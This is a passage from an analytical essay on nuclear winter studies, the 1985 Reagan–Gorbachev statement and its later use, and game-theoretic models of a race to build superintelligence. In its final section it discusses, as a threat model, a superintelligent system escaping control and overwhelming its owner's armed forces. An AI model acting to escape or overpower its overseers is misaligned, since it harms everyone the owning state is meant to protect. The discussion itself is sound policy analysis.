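| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

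The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. Croplands cool by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest war and nearly 15 °C in the largest. In the third and fourth years after the largest war, the main crops produce about 90 percent fewer calories.

The last column shows how many people, out of a population of 6.7 billion, would be left with no food under these assumptions about behaviour: stored food runs out in the first year, international trade in food stops, and each country gives people half the grain it would normally feed to animals. Each country then keeps as many people as possible alive on 1,911 calories a day and gives the others nothing.

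The halt in trade matters most in the smaller wars. By Xia and colleagues' figures, if trade stopped in a year without soot, domestic production would support only about 95 percent of people. That would leave roughly 350 million without food, more than the 255 million in the first row, where people eat some of the animals' grain. The 255 million therefore reflects the halt in trade at least as much as the soot. But if countries shared all their food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Equal sharing is unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

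If a war produced 150 million tonnes of soot, there would be too little food for sharing to save most people. The estimate of 5 billion deaths therefore depends mainly on whether a war would produce that much.

Xia and colleagues left out some things that would reduce deaths, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and food made from seaweed or bacteria. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, which would increase deaths.

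### The dispute over the fires

The most important challenge to these estimates came from Los Alamos. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest of the wars above, in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit India and Pakistan. Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague had studied the same war in 2014. They put 5 million tonnes of soot into a climate model at a height of about 9 to 13 kilometres and let sunlight lift it into the stratosphere. Reisner's group used the same climate model but first simulated the fires to estimate how much soot they would produce and how high it would rise.

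Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. The effect on global temperature was small and faded within five years. When they put 5 million tonnes at the height Mills and colleagues had used, they got similar results. The two groups therefore agree on roughly what soot does to the climate once it is high enough, but disagree about how much of it the fires would send that high.

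Robock and Toon objected in 2019 that Reisner's group at Los Alamos had modelled the wrong place. The group had used a suburb of Atlanta because it lacked data on South Asian cities and because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. By Robock's calculation, the suburb had only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn, far below what a firestorm needs. The dense cities in the Rutgers scenario had at least 126. The simulation also lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. It used dry air, so no moisture could condense in the smoke and release heat that would carry the smoke higher.

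In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group agreed that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities. Many of their buildings are concrete, and the blast would turn these into rubble that smoulders for lack of oxygen. The group also repeated the simulation with 72 times as much fuel. According to Hess, this produced only about six times as much soot, because the fire ran out of oxygen. The group added that its simulation had turned all the burned fuel into soot, which overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

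These are good reasons to doubt that a city would produce as much soot as Toon's group assumed, but they are weaker evidence about how high the soot would rise. The group conceded that the effect of moisture needed more research, because condensation might lift the smoke or might remove it through rain.

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war with different software. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that the soot affected the climate for about four years, not the 8 to 15 found in earlier studies. According to ZME Science's summary, fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. Toon's group and Reisner's may therefore each have been roughly right about the kind of fire they assumed, but nobody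 yet knows which kind a modern city would have.

### What later work has added

The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not choose between the groups. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It criticised many earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. It proposed that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. It also recommended that several groups run their models on identical cases, as climate scientists do for global warming. The National Academies disclose that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, paid for the study. But the committee's call for so much more research makes it unlikely that it was trying to dismiss nuclear winter.

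Cheung and colleagues simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two-thirds of the soot disappeared within a year, compared with less than a third in most earlier studies. With 12 million tonnes, the world was slightly warmer than normal in the first summer, before a long, mild cooling began. Doubling the soot more than tripled the later cooling, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C, because a thicker cloud of soot heats up more and rises higher. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so the results justify caution about the larger estimates but don't refute them.

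In *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, Piacente (2026) reports a University of Exeter simulation in which a war on the Ukraine-Russia border cooled parts of Russia by up to 5 °C and parts of the United States by up to 4 °C. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which 5 million tonnes of soot destroyed about 40 percent of the world's ozone. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) describes new modelling in which such a war damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. The first two results start with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, so they don't show whether the fires would put it there.

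In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war on the climate, farming, health and society. It is the UN's first broad study of the subject since 1988. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counts 144 countries in favour of the resolution, including China, but Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

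One member of the UN panel, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos and helped write the lab's reply to Robock (New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). Another, the physician and atomic-bomb survivor Masao Tomonaga, told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, however, more than a billion people survive.

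### Whether an attacker would be deterred

In 1983, Sagan argued that a large first strike might be suicidal even if nobody retaliated, an idea now called self-deterrence. Xia and colleagues' national figures show how much the harm to the attacker depends on the amount of soot. The table gives the change in food available in the second year, again assuming that trade stops and people eat half the grain normally fed to animals.

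| Soot (million tonnes) | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +71% | +25% | −2% |
| 16 | −0.5% | −56% | −41% |
| 27 | −33% | −81% | −60% |
| 47 | −79% | −89% | −82% |
| 150 | −99% | −99% | −100% |

The United States gains food in the first row because it grows so much grain for animals and export. Russia, which is colder, would lose more than half its food at 16 million tonnes, while the American supply would hardly change. Fear of nuclear winter should therefore restrain Russia sooner than the United States.

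The amount of soot depends on the targets. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, each 100-kiloton weapon used on a city produces between about 34,000 and 150,000 tonnes of soot. At the lowest rate, 500 such weapons would produce 17 million tonnes, but in the scenario that uses 500, they produce 47 million. An American attacker could lose almost no food or nearly four-fifths of it. A disarming strike aims mainly at silos, many of them in open country with little to burn. It would cause a nuclear winter only if it also set fire to many cities, which could happen because bases, ports and command centres lie in or near them.

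An attack can be a mistake even if nuclear winter is unlikely. With the values used earlier for Oppenheimer's two scorpions, it is a mistake whenever the chance of ruin is above 10 percent. A leader who was 80 percent sure that Reisner's group was right, and expected ruin if it was wrong, should therefore not attack.

However, leaders may not reason this way, and they may never hear about the risk, in which case it cannot restrain them. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* (defensehub) summarises a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which argues that American security officials neglect nuclear winter and that government interest has collapsed since the 1980s. The officers who wrote the 1960 war plan left fire out of their damage estimates.

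Self-deterrence is also weaker when a government expects to be attacked. In the earlier example of mutual fear, with values of −50 for striking first and −100 for being struck, striking first was the better choice once the probability of being attacked exceeded 50 percent. Suppose a nuclear winter would lower both values by 40, to −90 and −140, whoever started the war. The threshold then rises to 64 percent. The prospect of famine makes waiting more attractive, but striking first is still better than being struck.

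The risk of nuclear winter also makes retaliation less believable. A country that has just lost its missiles but not its cities would have a strong reason not to burn the enemy's cities, since the smoke might starve its own survivors, and an attacker could count on that restraint.

Sagan suggested a very rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, and wanted both powers to cut their arsenals below it. But an official could also use the threshold to plan an attack just below it. Hess reports Reisner's estimate that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. That estimate could make an attack on 30 cities look safe.

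Such a plan would depend on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, and the damage grows gradually rather than beginning at a fixed point. Much of the harm might occur even without smoke. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food supplies, power and finance far from the explosions. The attacker also would not control the total number of burning cities, because if it burned 30 and the enemy burned 100 in reply, the smoke would come from all 130.

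Retaliation would therefore still be the main danger for an attacker that tried to stay below the threshold. To best avoid both retaliation and nuclear winter, an attacker would have to destroy every enemy weapon while burning few cities. Lieber and Press thought accurate, low-yield weapons were making this more feasible.

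## The Reagan–Gorbachev statement of 1985 and its later use

In March 1982 Caspar Weinberger signed his secret plan for American forces to prevail in a long nuclear war. On March 31, a reporter asked President Reagan whether such a war could be won, and he said he didn't believe "there could be any winners". Within three weeks he had turned that answer into the sentence that he and Mikhail Gorbachev would agree on in 1985.

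### When Reagan first used the sentence

Arms Control Wonk's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, dates Reagan's first use of the sentence to his speech to the Japanese parliament in November 1983. The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, dates it to April 1982. The speech texts show that Wittner is right. Reagan said the exact sentence in a radio address on 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), nearly 19 months before he used slightly different wording in the speech in Japan (Reagan Library, 1983).

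| Date | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1982 | Radio address | "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| 11 November 1983 | Speech to the Diet | "can never be won and must never be fought" |
| January 1984 | State of the Union address | as in April 1982 |
| 31 October 1985 | Letter to Gorbachev | as in April 1982 |
| 21 November 1985 | Joint statement at Geneva | as in April 1982 |

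From the start, Reagan used the sentence alongside a case for buying weapons. In the radio address he said that every American government of the nuclear age had had to recognise its truth, and he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He then argued that a balance of power had kept the peace for 37 years, but that the United States had altered it in the 1970s by holding back its forces while the Soviet Union built up, and now needed to modernise.

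In Tokyo, Reagan said that the only value of nuclear weapons was to make sure nobody could ever use them, and that he dreamed of seeing them banished from the Earth. Two months later, in his State of the Union address, he spoke directly to the "People of the Soviet Union" and called this the only sane policy for both countries (The Christian Science Monitor, *Excerpts from the Address*, 1984).

### Why his language changed

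The protesters Reagan addressed in April 1982 mostly supported the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The Democratic Party later backed the campaign. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw it as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. From the spring of 1982 McFarlane ran a group of officials from several agencies and sent them to 14 big media markets to argue against the freeze. Each official had to make at least four appearances in 30 days.

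This is good evidence for the timing. The radio address came as that effort began, and in it Reagan spoke directly to the protesters. But he rejected the freeze they wanted, because he thought it would preserve a Soviet lead, and in November he claimed that Soviet agents had started the movement. The conservative activist Terry Dolan still complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

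Western European governments were under similar pressure. NATO planned to base 572 intermediate-range missiles in Europe from late 1983, in reply to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at European targets. In November 1981, in *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, Reagan (1981) offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union withdrew its own, a proposal known as the zero option. Huge demonstrations followed in 1982 and 1983. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the American arms control agency, recalled that allied governments were "scared to death" of their own publics, and the Dutch put off accepting missiles until 1985. George Shultz, the secretary of state from mid-1982, concluded that Europeans would accept the missiles only if they saw an honest negotiation. This pressure explains American bargaining positions better than it explains Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, which he first made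 in a broadcast to Americans.

The sentence predates the war scare of 1983, so the scare cannot have produced it. In September of that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Arms Control Wonk, the exercise alarmed senior Soviet leaders, and Soviet agents watched for signs of war such as lights burning late at the Pentagon and unusual activity at blood banks. Krepon writes that Reagan began to understand late that year how much his rhetoric and military build-up had disturbed the Soviet leaders.

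The scare may explain why Reagan spoke to the Soviet people in January 1984. But in a speech earlier that month, he called talk of an increased danger of conflict "profoundly mistaken" and said that stronger American deterrence had made the world safer (American Rhetoric, 1984). His government had also begun to change course before the scare. The Office of the Historian dates the administration's four-part policy towards Moscow to January 1983, and *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free* (2021) describes Shultz opening new channels to Soviet leaders well before Gorbachev took power.

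Reagan's own convictions were much older. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* reports that in December 1945 he planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, until the film studio that employed him stopped him. A belief he had held since 1945 cannot explain why he changed his language in 1982, especially as he had belonged in some of the intervening years to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against arms control treaties. The change was probably a response to protest. His conviction helps explain why he kept repeating the sentence after his re-election, when he no longer had to face the voters, and why he pressed for abolition against the advice of most of his officials.

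### How the sentence entered the joint statement

The Soviet side asked for such a statement. On 12 September 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan suggesting an understanding on the "inadmissibility of nuclear war", and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, followed with draft language. In his reply of 31 October, Reagan offered his own sentence instead and warned that vague or rhetorical language had in the past raised expectations that the two countries could not sustain (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1985).

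At Geneva, Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and the Soviet diplomat Aleksandr Bessmertnykh negotiated the joint statement through the night of 20 November. Shultz recalled that they finished at about six in the morning. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says that no formal record of their talks was found, so nobody can say what either side conceded to get particular wording. The letter makes it very likely that the English sentence came from the American side.

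The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, worded the statement differently when it welcomed the summit. It said the two leaders had agreed that nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and could have no winners. Taken literally, this would have left more room for retaliation than the American wording, because a country that retaliates fights a nuclear war without unleashing one.

Few people at the time thought the sentence was news. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* reported that the leaders had "reaffirmed previous promises" that neither country wanted war with the other.

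### What it commits a government to

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the same passage, they pledged to try to prevent any war between their countries, conventional or nuclear, and not to seek military superiority. The passage set no limits on weapons and named no specific act that either side had to avoid.

Neither government meant "must never be fought" to rule out retaliation, as it literally does, since both kept forces ready to retaliate and believed this readiness prevented war. But once retaliation is allowed, the sentence no longer bans using the weapons, and it does not distinguish using them first from using them second.

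Both governments had already made pledges that distinguished striking first from responding to an attack. In June 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States declined to match this pledge because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion. That November, Reagan promised only that the United States would "never use its forces except in response to attack" (Reagan Library (1982)), which left open a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. The Geneva statement did not rule out such a reply.

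The 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" did not forbid threats. A government can believe that everyone would lose a nuclear war and still threaten to risk one, like Schelling's driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker. The threat frightens people because they believe a nuclear war "cannot be won". Carrying it out would be much harder to reconcile with "must never be fought", unless the government persuaded itself that a few explosions did not amount to a nuclear war.

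About 20 years later, Gorbachev wrote that the "inescapable logical consequence" of the sentence was a genuine effort to reduce nuclear weapons, as a step toward eliminating them. On this view, if nobody can win a nuclear war and any such war would be a disaster, the safest course is to get rid of the weapons. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister in 1985, also feared nuclear war but opposed abolition. She believed that the prospect of nuclear war kept the Soviet Union from starting a conventional one, and that abolition would remove this deterrent.

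Thatcher and Gorbachev's disagreement depends on probabilities that the sentence leaves out. Suppose a nuclear war would cause a loss of 100 and a conventional war between the great powers a loss of 20. With nuclear weapons, the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 percent and that of a purely conventional war is close to zero, so the expected loss is 0.5 a year. Without them, the yearly chance of a conventional war is 3 percent, so the expected loss is 0.6. On these numbers Thatcher is right. If the chance of nuclear war is instead 1 percent, the expected loss with the weapons rises to 1.0, and Gorbachev is right. In either case, both could agree that a nuclear war would be five times as bad as a conventional one and that nobody would win it.

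The argument for large reductions is therefore nearly "inescapable", though the argument for abolition is not. The United States and the Soviet Union each had far more warheads than they needed to ruin the other after absorbing an attack, and both had just promised not to seek superiority. Someone who wanted the weapons only to deter an attack had little reason to keep most of them.

### Whether the words led to the treaties

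At Geneva, the leaders promised to speed up negotiations that later produced two treaties. The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, reduced their long-range weapons. In The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz described the sentence as the start of the reductions in weapons. The European Leadership Network, which campaigns for governments to repeat the sentence, says it "paved the way" for the treaties.

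The sequence of events gives little support to such a direct link. The main American proposals predated the statement. Reagan had offered the zero option in 1981, and in his October 1985 letter he had accepted the aim of cutting strategic forces by half. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the momentum on arms control "had all but disappeared" after Geneva.

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a small group on the Soviet General Staff had begun work on the plan in the spring of 1985, months before the Geneva summit. They thought the United States would almost certainly refuse. If it accepted, Akhromeyev reasoned, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons, as Thatcher feared.

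Weinberger and Adelman dismissed the plan as largely propaganda, but Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000 to abolish nuclear weapons. Although his formal reply took up only the part about intermediate-range missiles, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on abolition when they met at Reykjavik that October. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that they settle this dispute before agreeing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), and the two governments signed it within ten months.

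Supporters of Reagan's build-up credit the missiles that NATO deployed from late 1983, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. Some Soviet evidence supports them. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote Gorbachev describing the American Pershing II missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple". But when the missiles arrived, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and the large concessions came only under a new leader who also wanted to free the Soviet economy from the arms race. Wittner credits the protesters, and cites notes of a Politburo meeting where Gorbachev described his February 1987 offer as a response to world public opinion. Gorbachev may have stressed whichever reason he thought would win his colleagues' support, so the notes don't show how much weight he gave each reason.

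Soviet officers had also been changing their minds for years, and by the time Gorbachev took office, the military leadership doubted it could win a nuclear war. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 examined the standard plan, which called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. They found that on a nuclear battlefield the armies could not manage even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation sickness. The planners kept this to themselves because Communist doctrine still required victory in the official exercises.

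The meeting at Geneva probably mattered more than the wording of the statement. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev discovered there that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that this made him keen to propose abolition. The statement alone could hardly have convinced him, because Reagan could have agreed to it without meaning it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by arming while its rival disarms, so it has reason to talk peace and keep building. In an assurance game, it would rather disarm if its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying. Words can help two governments in an assurance game, but each still has to work out which game it is in.

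The actions of the United States and the Soviet Union were better evidence that they meant what they said. Under the INF Treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and let each other's inspectors watch. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence when they signed the treaty in Washington (Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* (1987)) and again in Moscow in 1988 (Alpha History), by which time each had some reason to believe the other.

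### From the restatements of 2021 to the end of New START

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so later that month. Britain and France held back from endorsing it. According to the European Leadership Network, some of their officials argued privately that the sentence would change nothing because it was already implicit in policy. Others worried that it would bring pressure for changes they did not want. The first group treated the sentence as compatible with deterrence, while the second feared that the public would read it as Gorbachev did.

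On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) jointly repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. The addition addressed British and French worries about the statement by including the case for keeping the weapons.

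Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history, and three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. In November 2024 he approved a revised doctrine under which Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power supported it.

These threats broke no promise in the January statement, although they were hard to reconcile with its tone. They also relied on other governments believing that a nuclear war would be ruinous. NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own troops out of the fighting, and gave fear of escalation as one reason. They had never promised to fight for Ukraine, however, so the effect of the threats is hard to isolate. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, declared the use or threat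 of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Gorbachev had suggested that word in 1985. Unlike the Geneva sentence, the declaration covered threats, but it had no means of enforcement, and Russian officials continued to make them.

The 1985 statement has outlasted the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated it. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, was then the only one still restricting their long-range weapons. Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges under the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

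Both countries can now legally put more warheads on missiles they already have, and neither has inspectors to count them. Each has to estimate the other's numbers from satellites and spies, and a cautious planner will tend to assume the higher figure.

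## The argument that a race to superintelligence has no winner

Reagan and Gorbachev, whose governments both had nuclear weapons, said that a nuclear war cannot be won. Several writers now make a similar claim about a race to build superintelligence, which does not yet exist. They argue that a state racing to build it first will spend less time making it safe. If nobody can control the resulting system, it will harm everyone, including the state that built it, so that state may gain nothing by finishing first.

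A nuclear attacker mainly had to fear retaliation, but in this argument the danger to the winner comes from its own superintelligence, whatever the loser does. The closest nuclear parallel is self-deterrence, the idea that a country might hold back from attacking because smoke from its own bombs could ruin its harvests.

In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, the American senator Ed Markey gave a separate warning about AI in today's armed forces, writing that "we will all lose" if countries rush to adopt militarised AI. He feared that automated launch systems could start a nuclear war by mistake, or that faster decisions could let a conflict escalate out of control. Governments could remove much of that danger by keeping people in charge of launches, even if they kept racing to superintelligence.

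### A model of teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would give up. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

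A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the added risk matters only if the team wins. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

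With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1, that chance is one half. If µ is larger, differences in capability matter more to who wins, so a team gains less by being reckless. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a µ of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
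| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the danger, and so do fewer teams in most cases. Surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities increases it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal only to its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, which has a value of 1, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 1 or more allows full precautions.

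This result doesn't necessarily undermine arms control, which depends on inspection, because every team in the model has to race. Learning that a rival is strong may make a team more reckless, but the model leaves out the choice to stop, which a team could have reason to make if it learned that a rival had stopped. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs.

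They assumed, without trying to show it, that skimping on safety makes a disaster more likely. Their result describes what competitors do if that is true.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes two assumptions held by people who favour a race and argues that they are reasons against one. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state built it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the advantage might be "comparable only with nuclear weapons". The second is that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. Without defending either assumption, the paper argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring three dangers, one after another.

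A race to superintelligence could cause a war before either side reaches it. A military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's ability to retaliate. A government that saw its rival close to superintelligence would therefore expect to lose that ability, and might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

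The racing state could avoid this in three ways:

- The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
- The state might keep its project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and power supplies.
- The rival might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

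Spying makes secrecy even harder, and a rival whose spies can copy the leading system can keep up with little effort. Security good enough to stop them gives the rival more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general, but they argued that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could also overwhelm those of its owner. The risk would rise because rivals could keep up with slow progress, so a decisive lead requires a very sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI has begun to do the research. Engineers would then have little time to find new methods of control if the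 old ones failed.

Even if the state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, a few people would still hold the same decisive advantage over their own country. A US government that raced to protect democracy from a Chinese victory might lose democracy at home to whoever ran the American project.

Even if a state has an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it has only a 51 percent chance of getting past them all.

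The argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to spread gradually through many economies, as electricity did. But if AI spreads that way, a country that comes second can catch up, which removes the main reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States might want a general lead in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

A government that fears superintelligence might still build it if holding back seems riskier. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, with results just as bad for Americans. Building is then the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would make holding back safer.

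Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged in the order that fits their text, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak inspections would provide enough assurance. This result depends on racing alone being worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

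Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see military secrets. They think a treaty covering all AI would fail because civilian and military AI are so alike and will be so widely used. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make it harder to spot.

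Companies already use very large data centres to train commercial systems, so inspectors might have to judge what a training run was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal board faced a similar problem with enrichment plants in 1946.

### What a race is worth to each side

An invented example shows how much the conclusion depends on the chance of disaster. Two states each choose whether to race. Each values winning at 100, a rival's win at −50, mutual restraint at 10 and a disaster at −100. Let r be the chance of disaster if anyone races, and suppose that if both race, each wins half the time.

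If both sides race and there is no disaster, each side's expected payoff is 25, the average of 100 and −50. Including the risk of disaster, it is 25(1 − r) − 100r, or 25 − 125r. If only one side races, its expected payoff is 100 − 200r, and the other side's is −50 − 50r.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90 | 18.75 | −52.5 |
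| 30% | 10 | 40 | −12.5 | −65 |
| 60% | 10 | −20 | −50 | −80 |

Below 12 percent, both states prefer racing to mutual restraint, even though either could lose the race. Between 12 and 45 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 45 percent, they are in an assurance game, because racing alone is worth less to each state than mutual restraint.

As r, the chance of disaster, rises, a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back. If r is 50 percent, a state should hold back only if it is more than 79 percent confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 50 percent when r is 60 percent, and to 18 percent when r is 80 percent.

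In this example, a state never gains by holding back alone, however dangerous the race is. If its rival races, racing too is better by 75(1 − r), which is positive unless disaster is certain. Withdrawing leaves the risk of disaster, r, unchanged and gives the rival the prize if the rival's system works.

That result depends on r staying the same when only one state races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team without competitors has no reason to skimp on safety, so its r would fall to zero. A state that held back alone would then get −50, which is better than the expected payoff from mutual racing if the race carried more than a 60 percent chance of disaster. But the state that kept racing would get 100, so each would want the other to stop, as in a game of chicken.

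Whether the race has no winner depends even more on how much the racers value winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, not domination, and conclude that any "non-negligible" chance of catastrophe makes both prefer restraint. This is right for a state that wants only to be safe. If winning is worth 10, the same as mutual restraint, then any chance of disaster makes racing alone worse than restraint. But a state that values winning at 100 would still want to race alone even with a 30 percent chance of disaster.

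A state's choice also depends on its position in the race. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, it prefers mutual racing to restraint as long as r is below about 35 percent, while its rival prefers restraint at any r. Any agreement needs the leader's consent, but the leader has less reason than its rival to sign one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The example suggests that it could do so only if governments judge the danger to be high or the prize to be small.

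### The case for racing

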